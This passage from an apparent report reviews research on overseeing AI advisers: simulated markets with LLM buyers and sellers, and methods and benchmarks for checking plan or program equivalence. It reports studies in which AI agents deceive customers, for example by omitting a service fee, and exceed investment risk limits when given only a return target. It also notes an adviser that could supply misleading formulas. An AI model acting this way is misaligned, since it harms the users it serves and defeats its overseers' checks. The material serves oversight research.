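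*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested how AI buyers cope with such sellers. Copies of GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, played four experts and four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a small or a large problem and gains 10 if an expert solves it. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem, while the costly treatment costs 6 and solves either. A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

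In one version of the game, the consumer can see which treatment the expert carried out. This prevents overcharging but does not reveal whether the treatment was the right one. A self-interested expert sells whichever treatment has the higher markup, so equal markups remove the reason to sell the wrong one. The table shows the result for four pairs of prices, assuming that an expert with equal markups is honest.

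| Price of cheap / costly treatment | Markup on cheap / costly | What the expert sells | Consumer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | Whichever is needed | 5 |
| 5 / 9 | 3 / 3 | Whichever is needed | 3 |
| 4 / 7 | 2 / 1 | Always the cheap one | 1 |
| 3 / 8 | 1 / 2 | Always the costly one | 2 |

The third row looks cheaper than the second but is worse for the consumer, who pays 4 and has the problem solved only half the time. In the last row, which is over-treatment, the consumer is always cured and does slightly better than by staying out, but pays 8 even when a treatment priced at 3 would have worked.

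Erlei and Meub told some experts to maximise their own payoff. These experts set average prices of 5 and 9, and no consumer bought from them. Experts with no stated goal set average prices of 4 and 7, and every consumer bought. Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers looked at the price levels and ignored what the markups revealed about the experts' incentives.

The purchases at 4 and 7 support this better than the refusals at 5 and 9. Most experts who charged 5 and 9 intended to under-treat despite their equal markups, so consumers who distrusted them were right not to buy. At 4 and 7, consumers had a visible reason for distrust but bought anyway.

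Consumers did not learn to infer the experts' incentives with practice. When Erlei and Meub ran the game for 16 rounds without making the treatment visible, competition pushed prices down and almost every consumer was buying by the fourth round, but the self-interested experts kept under-treating nearly everyone with a large problem. When consumers could recognise individual experts and avoid those who had cheated them, the four consumers earned a total of $55 on average. They would have earned about $102 if they had all stayed out. With experts who had no stated goal, however, being able to recognise them raised consumers' earnings.

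Erlei and Meub compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people played the same game. Making the treatment visible raised people's share of the possible gains from trade from 13% to 34%, but lowered the share for AI agents with no stated goal from 47% to 9%. A rule that helps human buyers notice a bad offer may therefore not help AI buyers, or may even hurt them.

None of this directly measures how often an AI buyer accepts a needlessly elaborate remedy. The default and self-interested experts made more money by under-treating and overcharging, and over-treatment was common only among experts whom Erlei and Meub had told to care about fairness. The study does show a buyer overlooking a visible clue. The client with the four contracts has less information, because the proposal does not show the adviser's markup.

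### An assistant that removes the extra charge

An AI can also help a buyer who struggles to find time to act. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models play the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. Each rental comes with a pre-selected add-on costing up to $12. The renter can cancel it online in two minutes, but only before a deadline that appears deep in a twenty-clause agreement. The renter can avoid a separate refuelling charge only by driving to a pump, which an assistant can't do.

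Before running any markets, Huang and Xiao measured how renters behaved with and without an assistant. A renter alone read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that had permission to cancel it, the figure rose to 97%. With an assistant that could only give advice, it was still 93%, because the renter usually followed a concrete plan after approving it. The assistant was the same model as the renter and so no more capable, but it had a clean context and access to every company's small print, while the renter was busy with a day of errands.

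The employees with 48 health plans misjudged their options, and explaining the consequences helped them. The simulated renters, by contrast, read the terms and then didn't act. Companies can exploit this failure to act even when renters have a capable assistant. When companies accepted cancellations only by telephone, assisted renters cancelled in time on just 13% of rentals.

Huang and Xiao then ran 30 markets in which half of the 200 renters received an assistant. They ran each market several times with the same renters and the same random events, sometimes letting the companies respond and sometimes holding their prices and terms fixed. With fixed terms, renters with assistants saved an average of $13.70 a day. When the companies could respond, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 and cut the fees, which reduced the saving by about a third, to $8.70.

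About $3.70 of the remaining saving arose because renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car and had to spend $120 on taxis. Companies can't easily recover that part by raising their rates. The companies regained 55% of their lost fee income, with a margin of error of 31 percentage points either way.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the advertised price rises as more customers avoid the hidden charge, so people without an assistant might pay more. Huang and Xiao forecast that unassisted renters would pay $3.60 a day more, using a version of the market in which simple rules replaced the language models. In the 30 simulated markets, the increase was $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94, so it could not be distinguished from zero.

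### How far to trust a simulated market

That last result depends heavily on which model plays the companies. When Huang and Xiao changed only the companies' model, the companies charged no fees 87% of the time. Such companies would pose little risk to renters without an assistant, but nobody knows which model behaves more like a real rental firm.

The simulated renters are not much like people either. Huang and Xiao cite a study that tracked shoppers online and found that between 0.1% and 1% of them opened a software licence, while the simulated renters read the terms on most days. Huang and Xiao had decided in advance that so much reading would disqualify the model as a stand-in for ordinary customers, so they restricted their conclusions to a population that reads carefully but acts poorly. The 36% and the $8.70 are therefore not estimates of how often real customers cancel an add-on and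 how much they would save.

A simulation can repeat the same day with one thing changed, which is impossible in a real market. Because the renters and the random events were identical, Huang and Xiao could attribute the lost third of the saving to the companies' response. When the question is about AI buyers, a model playing a buyer is the subject of the study rather than a stand-in. Erlei and Meub observed what GPT-5.1 did with a misleading pair of prices. It is unclear whether the model would do the same with real money, in a less artificial market and with different instructions, or whether newer models would.

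The 97% figure also comes from a case that was easy to notice. The add-on was a separate item with its own price and cancellation page, so the assistant only had to find and remove it. An assistant can't remove the markup in the four-contract package that way.

### Disloyal agents and harmful agents

Two other studies from 2026 test whether AI agents protect or damage people's financial interests. Neither measures this failure, though their titles suggest that they might.

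Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested agents that act for one party and deal with another. They measured how much private information an agent gave away, such as the most a tenant would pay in rent, and how often misleading material changed its decision. In their financial-advice scenarios, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about how soon the user might need the money. Such an agent would be a poor overseer. But the researchers planted manipulative material for the agent to resist, whereas every statement in the proposal for the four contracts can be true. An agent might therefore reject all the invented endorsements and still fail to consider the deposit.

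Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, looked at the seller's side. They gave eight models 828 tasks, such as managing a portfolio or setting a price, and recorded how often the agents broke a rule, deceived someone, discriminated or misused private data. The rates ranged from 8.5% to 40.6% of the cases in which the models acted. In one example of deception, an agent advertises a meal for two at 61.9 yuan and leaves out the service fee. All eight models refused when a user openly asked them to exceed a limit on risky investments, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they were given only a target return to meet.

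These results make it more plausible that an AI would propose a plan with a hidden charge or risk, even if nobody asked for one. They don't show how often another AI would notice the charge or risk. A more direct test would offer an AI buyer an accurately described product that costs more than an equivalent one, first with both listed and then with the cheaper one left out, and count how often it bought the more expensive one.

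## Can a computer prove that two plans do the same thing?

The buyers in those studies judged products by eye or by rough arithmetic. If an overseer has both plans in a precise form, such as computer code or a payoff formula, a computer can compare them. Engineers call this equivalence checking, which means proving that two programs or designs behave alike or finding an input on which they differ. Chip designers do it routinely. But no method works for every pair of programs, and for some pairs a method that works in principle would take centuries.

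### Why no method works for every program

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. If one could, it could also decide whether any program M finishes on any input w. Suppose program A runs M on w, discards the result and prints 0, while program B prints 0 immediately. A and B are equivalent exactly when M finishes on w. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always predict whether another will finish. If one could, a programmer could write a program that computes the prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

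Turing's result rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but it does not prevent a proof about a particular pair of programs. Many plans also have a finite number of possible inputs. If the share index in the client's four-contract package moves in steps of 0.01 and never exceeds 1,000,000, there are about 100 million possible values, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. A product tied to five such indices has about 10⁴⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

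A Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into an output, has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can compare two circuits with n input bits by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. With 64 bits, enough for two 32-bit whole numbers, this would take 585 years at a billion inputs a second.

A much faster method for all circuits probably doesn't exist, because circuit equivalence is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is an input on which the circuits differ. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP, and so for every problem in NP, where "yes" answers have the short certificates.

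The proof of completeness compares an arbitrary logical formula F with a circuit that always outputs 0. The two are equivalent exactly when no input makes F true, and deciding whether any input does is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard hard problem in NP. So if F describes when an exception in a contract applies, deciding whether the exception could ever apply is as hard as circuit equivalence in general. A critic who knows of a difference between two circuits can always show it with one input, but nobody knows whether equivalent circuits always have a short proof of equivalence.

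### What the new algorithms for 3-SAT change

Most equivalence checkers for circuits translate the comparison into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, so faster SAT algorithms should speed them up. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins at most three variables, or their negations, with "or". Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, better algorithms could reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but that fraction could not be made arbitrarily small.

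OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as 2 raised to a power that grows like

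n × log log n / √(log n)

so 3-SAT no longer needs exponential time. The multiplier of n shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.31 for 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. The algorithms are also far from polynomial time, and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, remains open.

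When the formula comes from a circuit, n counts gates as well as inputs, because the standard encoding, named after Grigori Tseitin, has a variable for every gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, it adds the clauses (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z), which force z to equal "x or y". The formula has clauses and extra variables in proportion to the number of gates, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) sets out. For two circuits with s gates between them, the exponent is therefore roughly s × log log s / √(log s). This improves on trying every possible input only if the circuits have few gates for each input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method has 64 inputs, but it needs 1,024 gates just to multiply each bit of one number by each bit of the other.

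*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in problems about networks. A natural way to encode the requirement that a solution be connected uses about n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to run in subexponential time.

Nobody will run these algorithms on a real circuit. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the better of OpenAI's two versions is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method so that, in the favourable case of one clause per variable, its proved bound overtakes the best earlier algorithms at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses instead of 2³³⁸⁵⁸. That is still far more clauses than there are atoms in the observable universe,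 which has roughly 2²⁶⁶.

The theoretical limit has also moved only a little. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. A formula is a circuit whose size is roughly the formula's length, so if the conjecture is right, no equivalence checker can reduce the exponent to s^0.99, or to any other fixed power of s below 1, for all circuits. But the conjecture is also unproven. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input's length.

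### Asking a solver for a difference

Real circuits are seldom the hardest possible ones, and SAT solvers handle many large ones. These programs search for true or false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. For example, an office rule might release a payment if the manager approves it and at least one of the manager and the director approves it. If m means the manager approves and d means the director approves, the rule is "m and (m or d)", and the proposed simpler rule is "m".

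To compare them, an engineer gives both circuits the same inputs and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The combined circuit is called a miter. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) explains that if a solver finds an input that makes the miter output 1, that input distinguishes the circuits. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. In the office example, a manager's approval makes "m or d" true and so releases the payment under both rules, while a refusal blocks it under both. The miter never outputs 1, which proves that the director's signature makes no difference to the payment. If the rule had been "m and d", the solver would have returned the case where the manager approves and the director refuses.

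For large circuits, engineers split the comparison into smaller ones. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique for this called SAT sweeping. The checker first simulates both circuits on sample inputs and notes which pairs of internal signals agree on every sample. Working from the inputs towards the outputs, it then builds a small miter for each pair, proves or refutes their equality, and merges the equal ones, so little may be left to prove when it reaches the outputs.

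This works well when the circuits resemble each other inside. However, *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation software can rearrange a circuit so thoroughly that few internal signals match. Circuits with many XOR gates, such as multipliers, are also hard for solvers. A single 0 input settles an AND gate's output, but an XOR gate's output depends on both inputs, so the solver has to guess many values before it reaches a contradiction.

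Zhu and colleagues reorganised both circuits to bring out their similarities before giving them to the solver, and treated groups of XOR gates as linear equations. On 20 test cases built from 32-bit multipliers, their full method solved every case within 2,000 seconds on one processor core. Without the linear equations, the solver finished 7 in that time and 19 within an hour. Each of these multipliers has 64 input bits, so trying every input would take the 585 years mentioned above.

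*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) calls circuit equivalence checking a settled engineering task. That seems too strong for optimised multipliers, which Chen and colleagues still describe as a significant challenge. Their own tool uses a neural network to predict which standard design an optimised multiplier started from. It then takes a verified multiplier of that design from a library, and a SAT solver checks whether the optimised multiplier is equivalent to it. Since every multiplier in the library computes the same products, a wrong prediction can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

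An overseer could do the same with a plan. It may be easier to prove that an elaborate plan matches a tidier version of itself, and that the tidier version matches the simple plan, than to prove directly that the elaborate plan matches the simple one.

### Checking what a compiler produced

Programs are harder to compare than circuits because they have loops and memory. Compiler developers often use translation validation, which means checking each piece of code a compiler produces against the code it started from, rather than proving that the compiler is correct for every program. An overseer of an AI adviser can likewise check each plan individually, because this doesn't require understanding how the adviser arrived at it.

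*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Alive2, the leading translation validation tool for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. Alive2 turns the code before and after an optimisation into logical constraints for a solver. It checks for refinement, a relation slightly weaker than equivalence, which requires that the new code do only what the old code was allowed to do. In C, for example, the result of adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may replace the test "x + 1 > x" with "true", even though on most hardware the sum would wrap round to a negative number and the test would fail. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) applies translation validation to programs rewritten from one language into another.

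Alive2 can run automatically because it limits what it checks. It considers numbers of a fixed size, so a proof for 8-bit numbers does not cover 16-bit ones. For example, "x is less than 256" is true of every 8-bit number but not of every 16-bit number. It also unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. If two loops first differ on the thirteenth pass and Alive2 has made only twelve copies, it will miss the difference.

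Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) can cover every number size and every pass through a loop, but someone has to write the proof. Language models are beginning to do this, and for narrow kinds of change, ordinary software can do it. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) presents a tool that moves a block of code into a new function and calls that function instead, which is one of the most common ways of tidying code. The tool can also generate a Coq proof that the new code behaves the same as the old. So far it can do this only for a limited subset of Rust, so it can tidy more programs than it can generate proofs for. For the rest, programmers have to rely on tests, which Britton and colleagues call necessarily incomplete.

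### Proving that two loops agree

Suppose a simple plan costs the client 5 a month for n months. A more elaborate plan charges 7 a month and refunds 2.

```
i = 0; cost = 0              j = 0; charged = 0; refunded = 0
while i < n:                 while j < n:
    cost = cost + 5              charged = charged + 7
    i = i + 1                    refunded = refunded + 2
                                 j = j + 1
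```

Relational Hoare logic is a set of rules for reasoning about two programs side by side. A statement in this logic relates a fragment of one program to a fragment of the other: if a certain relation holds between their variables before both fragments run, another relation holds afterwards. To compare two loops, the prover proposes an invariant, a relation that should hold every time the programs reach the top of their loops. Here the invariant is

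i = j and cost = charged − refunded

The rule for loops has two conditions. First, whenever the invariant holds, both loops must continue or both must stop. They do here, because i and j are equal. Second, if both continue, the invariant must hold again after each loop runs its body once. It does, because i and j each rise by 1, while cost rises by 5 and charged − refunded rises by 7 − 2 = 5. The invariant also holds at the start, when all the variables are 0, so it still holds when the loops stop. The two plans therefore have the same net cost for every n, including values too large to test.

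Now suppose the refund falls to 1 from the thirteenth month. A check that unrolls twelve passes finds no difference. The loop rule fails, because in the thirteenth month cost rises by 5 and charged − refunded rises by 6. This failure doesn't prove that the plans differ, since a better invariant might have worked, but it gives the overseer a reason to check the thirteenth month. Running both plans for 13 months gives totals of 65 and 66, which is a counterexample to their equivalence.

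A product program puts the same reasoning into a form that ordinary verification software, which checks one program at a time, can use. It merges the two loops into one whose body runs both sets of instructions, and adds the assertion that cost = charged − refunded.

The hard part is finding the invariant, and Turing's result means no algorithm can always do so. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, work through two versions of a program that draws one row of a fractal image. Both repeatedly update a pair of numbers, x and y, for each pixel. The original resets them to 0 at the end of a pixel, and the optimised version does so at the start of the next one. The programs produce the same result, but their values of x and y don't always match at the top of the outer loop, as the obvious invariant would require. Between pixels in one run,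 the original holds (0, 0) at that point while the optimised version holds (5, 0). The proof therefore needs an invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row. Wang and colleagues note that although this single run refutes the obvious invariant, no single run could establish the correct one.

### When random tests come close to proof

Running both plans on random inputs takes little computation and requires no invariant. If the plans differ on a fraction q of inputs, k independent tests all miss the difference with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The client's package differs from a plain payment of 110 whenever the index ends below 80. If a tester draws index values uniformly at random between 0 and 200, each test has a 40% chance of revealing the difference, and ten tests all miss it with a probability of 0.6%. But if two programs differ on only one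 64-bit input, which an adversary could choose, even a billion random tests will almost certainly miss it.

Polynomials leave no room for such rare exceptions. A polynomial in one variable of degree d, other than zero itself, has at most d roots. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this idea to several variables. If a non-zero polynomial has total degree d, and a tester picks each variable independently and evenly from a finite set of N numbers, then

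probability that the polynomial equals 0 ≤ d / N

The optimised fractal program, for example, computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y². We can test whether the two expressions are identical by subtracting one from the other and evaluating the difference with x and y set to random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. If the expressions were not identical, their difference would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 2, and it would equal 0 with a probability of at most 2 in a million. Two independent tests reduce that limit to 4 in a trillion. A non-zero result proves that the expressions differ.

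The lemma does not apply to a payoff that includes an option. The package and the plain payment of 110 agree at every index value from 80 upwards, which two different polynomials could never do. The lemma also does not apply to programs with "if" statements, because a single condition can confine the difference between two programs to a tiny part of the inputs.

### The four contracts as a solver query

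The client's package pays S + max(110 − S, 0) − max(S − 110, 0) − max(80 − S, 0), where S is the final value of the index. To prove that it is equivalent to a deposit and a sold put, the overseer asks a solver that handles ordinary arithmetic to find an S of at least 0 for which

S + max(110 − S, 0) − max(S − 110, 0) ≠ 110

The sold put appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The solver splits the problem into two cases, which it can check without any information about options. If S is at most 110, the left side is S + (110 − S) − 0 = 110. If S is above 110, it is S + 0 − (S − 110) = 110. No value of S satisfies the query, so the equivalence holds for every index value, whole or fractional.

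The overseer can check other things about the same package by slightly changing the query. If asked for a difference between the whole package and the deposit alone, the solver could return the counterexample S = 60. If the call's strike were moved to 110.01, the solver would report the tiny mismatch, unless the overseer asked only for differences of more than 0.02.

A solver can also check dominance. The client's better alternative, selling the strike-80 put in the market and depositing the money, pays 113.40 − max(80 − S, 0). The solver will find no index value at which the package pays at least as much, so the alternative dominates. But the solver could not have supplied the alternative or the put's market price itself.

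### What the proof leaves out

All these proofs are about a model of the plan. The query contains only the payoffs at the end of the year. If the small print adds an annual account fee of 0.50, the solver will still prove that the package is equivalent to the deposit and the sold put, because the fee isn't in the formula. The proof also assumes that the seller of the strike-110 put pays. If the contracts allow the adviser to share the client's financial records, the formula omits that side effect too. The proofs behind the compiler optimisation that left a secret key in memory had the same kind of gap.

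Even experts can misjudge how much a machine-checked proof covers. Szeider compared OpenAI's paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the statement OpenAI had verified in Lean. The Lean statement was correct and sufficient to refute the hypothesis, but its bound was weaker than the paper's. Someone who heard only that the result was machine-checked could easily assume that the check covered the stronger bound.

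Whole plans are often hard to formalise, because no formula captures how a client would feel about a loss or whether a supplier will remain cooperative. But many of their parts can be formalised, especially contracts, code and cash flows. A structured product already has a payoff formula, and a program is already written in a formal language. If the overseer proves that three of the four contracts are equivalent to a deposit, the adviser still has to explain why the client shouldn't just open a deposit instead. The reason might be a tax rule or lower credit risk, which a person can examine without understanding options.

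The overseer can also add a variable b to the model, equal to 1 if the seller of the strike-110 put pays and 0 if it defaults, so that the put's payoff becomes b × max(110 − S, 0). The solver can now find a case where the three contracts don't pay 110. At S = 60 and b = 0, they pay only 60. The solver could not have introduced b itself, but once the overseer adds it, the solver can find the circumstances in which it matters.

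If the adviser supplies the formulas that model the plans, it can omit the account fee and still attach a valid proof that the plans are equivalent. It is safer for the overseer to derive the formulas from the contracts the client will sign and the code that will run. An error in that translation can still hide a difference between the plans, but the adviser can't choose which difference is hidden.

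## How well do language models judge and prove equivalence?

An overseer without a formula for either plan can still describe both to a language model and ask whether they are equivalent. The model can answer with just a yes or no, an explanation, or a proof for a separate program to check. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on short programs, where they can establish the right answer.

### Verdicts on 2,400 pairs of programs

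In *EquiBench*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked 19 language models whether the two programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent. The pairs fall into six categories, and half of the pairs in each are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%.

| Difference between the two programs | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python, variables renamed | 78.1% | 96.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | 68.6% | 89.0% |
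| Python, both of these changes | 68.5% | 88.5% |
| Assembly code, rewritten by an optimiser | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Graphics-card code, work done in a different order | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| C, statements removed | 49.0% | 76.2% |

The C pairs come closest to the overseer's question about extra steps. Wei and colleagues made equivalent pairs by removing statements that never affect the program, and non-equivalent pairs by removing statements that do. The average model did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

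None of the models is newer than April 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher, so the pattern of mistakes is more useful than the scores. Models tended to judge equivalence by how similar the programs looked. On graphics-card code, GPT-4o recognised none of the 200 equivalent pairs and the stronger o3-mini only 27.5%, though both identified over 90% of the non-equivalent ones. Mondal found a similar imbalance in *QuantumSemEval*, where 13 models compared quantum programs.

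When a software company checks whether two programs are equivalent, wrongly calling them different is the safer mistake, because it only blocks a harmless change. That mistake is more harmful for an overseer, who would miss the simple plan inside an elaborate one. The client's four contracts look nothing like a deposit and a sold put, so a model with this bias would classify the two plans as different, and the client would keep paying the markup.

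### Knowing that two programs differ, but not why

Newer scores on easier pairs are almost perfect. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five small changes to each of 418 short Python programs, such as renaming a variable, adding a line that does nothing, or swapping plus and minus. Half of the 4,500 test pairs are not equivalent, and in each of those exactly one change causes the difference. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly.

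The models then had to pick from a list the change that made two programs non-equivalent. Mistral-Small-24B had given the right verdict on 94.7% of pairs, but it found the responsible change in only 54.4% of the non-equivalent ones. When a program contained five changes, the model found the right one about a third of the time. Stronger models did much better, but only when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3-235B found the responsible change 93.5% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Without an instruction to do so, it found the change only 43.5% of the time, though it still got 88% of the verdicts right.

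An overseer who learns only that two plans differ can't tell whether the difference is trivial or a hidden charge. The four contracts differ from a deposit because of the sold put, and from a deposit with a sold put only in who might default. Depending on which outcomes are listed, "different" could be a defensible verdict in both cases, but only the sold put explains the client's possible loss.

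### Two fixes for the same bug

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested Opus-4.5 on 170 pairs of AI-written fixes for bugs in real projects. Both fixes in a pair were for the same bug, and the researchers deliberately favoured pairs that were hard to judge. Two fixes counted as equivalent if they gave the same results on the project's tests, which is a weaker requirement than behaving alike on every input. The model could read the whole project but not run it.

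One pair of fixes was for a web framework that has to print the last two digits of a year. The first fix called `format`, which in Python normally turns a number into text. Opus-4.5 reasoned that both fixes would print 76 for the year 476. But the project has its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first fix crashes.

Ugare and Chandra had a model fill in a template when judging whether two fixes were equivalent. The model had to describe what each fix changed, trace what each test would do under both, and name a test with different results if it judged the fixes different. The template nearly tripled the number of steps the model took and raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. Most of the gain was on equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. On non-equivalent pairs, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the model still judged about one in six of them equivalent.

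More detail does not always help. On a separate question about code, the model carefully traced five functions but confidently gave a wrong answer, because it missed that later code already handled the problem it had found.

### When an AI simplifies the plan itself

An overseer could instead ask a model to simplify the elaborate plan and then read only the short version. This works only if the two are equivalent. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models rewrite Python programs to make them simpler or faster. The models were told to leave unchanged any program they couldn't rewrite safely.

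Dristi and Dwyer compared 3,538 of the rewritten programs with the originals by running each pair on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, a technique called differential fuzzing. Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites changed the program's behaviour, depending on the model. Simplifying a program was about as likely to change its behaviour as speeding it up. The models were mostly old, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, so these rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

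The second finding depends less on the age of the models. Of the 933 rewrites that changed behaviour, 202, or about 22%, passed all of the original program's tests. If all the other rewrites passed too, about 7% of the passing rewrites were not equivalent to the original. More tests didn't necessarily help, since the tests missed a slightly larger share of the changes in the dataset with 21 tests per program than in the datasets with three and eight. The true numbers may be higher, because even 2,000 inputs can miss a rare difference.

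### Five current models write proofs

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can prove that two programs are equivalent. They invented two small languages so that the models could rely less on patterns learned from existing ones. The first uses strange symbols for familiar operations, such as a square for addition. The second also reverses every condition, so a loop runs while its condition is false.

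Each language has 100 pairs of programs, and each pair contains 25 to 86 statements in total. The models first gave a verdict on each pair and explained it in their own words. In a separate task, they wrote a proof in relational Hoare logic. A checker tested whether the steps followed the rules of the logic, and a solver tested any claims the model had assumed without deriving. The table combines the results for both languages.

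| Model | Correct verdict | Proof accepted at first attempt | Proof accepted after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Opus-5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% |

GPT-6-Luna had the lowest scores in any one language. With reversed conditions, 66% of its verdicts were correct and the checker accepted 36% of its proofs. Models that did well on verdicts did not always do well on proofs. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, came second on verdicts and last on proofs.

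The verdict scores have a serious limitation because all 200 pairs are equivalent. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs whose equivalence the solver had confirmed, so a program that always printed "equivalent" would score 100%. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would accept a false claim of equivalence, such as an adviser's assurance that the four contracts are just a deposit.

A smaller test within the study comes closer to this. Each model judged individual claims from its own proofs, and Wang and colleagues compared its answers with the solver's. The models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver refuted. These were single claims about small pieces of code, and nobody had written them to deceive.

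After a failed proof attempt, the model received a list of the rejected steps and refuted claims, and could revise its proof up to twice. These revisions raised the overall acceptance rate from 56.4% to 80%. But some of the first attempts failed because of their format. Of Opus-5.5's 91 rejected proofs, 58 were malformed, so much of its improvement may have come from fixing the format rather than from better reasoning.

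A model's proof can be accepted even when it leaves the solver to establish most of the equivalence. On the 146 pairs that both models eventually proved, GPT-6.1-Sol's assumptions covered about 7% of the program statements and GPT-6-Luna's covered about 77%. This matters for programs with loops, because the solver, like Alive2, checks only a limited number of loop iterations.

### The right verdict through a false step

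The fractal programs show that a plausible explanation can contain a false step and still reach the right verdict. The original program resets x and y at the end of each pixel, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Both add the number of updates for each pixel to a running total.

Opus-5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but steps 5 and 6 of its explanation contradict each other. In step 4, it showed that the two programs update x and y in the same way. In step 5, it claimed that x and y each have the same value in both programs whenever the outer loop, which moves from pixel to pixel, begins another pass. In step 6, it noted that the programs reset x and y at different times.

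Step 5 fails in Wang and colleagues' run of two pixels with three updates each, because after the first pixel x is already 0 in the original but still 5 in the optimised version. The mistake does not affect the verdict, since the optimised version resets x before using it again.

But if the programmer had forgotten that reset, the optimised version would start the second pixel at 5. It would reach its stopping value after one update instead of three, and the final total would be 4 instead of 6. Step 5 would sound just as convincing, so a reader who had accepted it would have no reason to look for this error.

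GPT-6.1-Sol also gave the right verdict, but its explanation left out how x and y are related between pixels, which its argument depends on. A reader has to work out most of the proof independently to find either problem, but if the proof is formal, the checker does this work. The checker rejects the claim in step 5 as an invariant, and in its accepted proof, Opus-5.5 replaced that claim with one that treats the gap between pixels as a separate case.

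### What each kind of answer is worth

A model's verdict is only as trustworthy as its record on similar pairs, both equivalent and non-equivalent. Even a good record can mislead if the adviser proposing the plan chooses what the model sees. Suppose a model approves 17% of false matches, as Opus-4.5 did on the hard bug fixes. If the adviser submits ten versions of a bad plan and the model's errors are independent, the model has about an 84% chance of approving at least one.

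An explanation gives the overseer specific claims to test. For example, running the two programs and looking at x shows that step 5 is wrong. But if nobody tests the claims, a detailed explanation is hardly better evidence than a verdict alone, and it may make the overseer overconfident.

With a proof, the overseer has to trust only the checker and the formal description of the plans, not the model, so even the adviser who profits from the package could write the proof. In a small experiment, *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) reports that a formal check caught all six cases in which an AI agent had wrongly claimed that two programs were equivalent. It caught some of them because it treats functions with different names as different unless it has evidence that they match. But a checker this strict also rejects some true claims. For example, it would reject the claim that two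 identical functions are equivalent if it had no information about them except their different names.

If the model's verdict is "different", a counterexample can replace a proof. A model that distinguishes the four contracts from the deposit should be able to supply an index value at which they differ, such as 60, which the overseer can check by hand.

### From short programs to plans in prose

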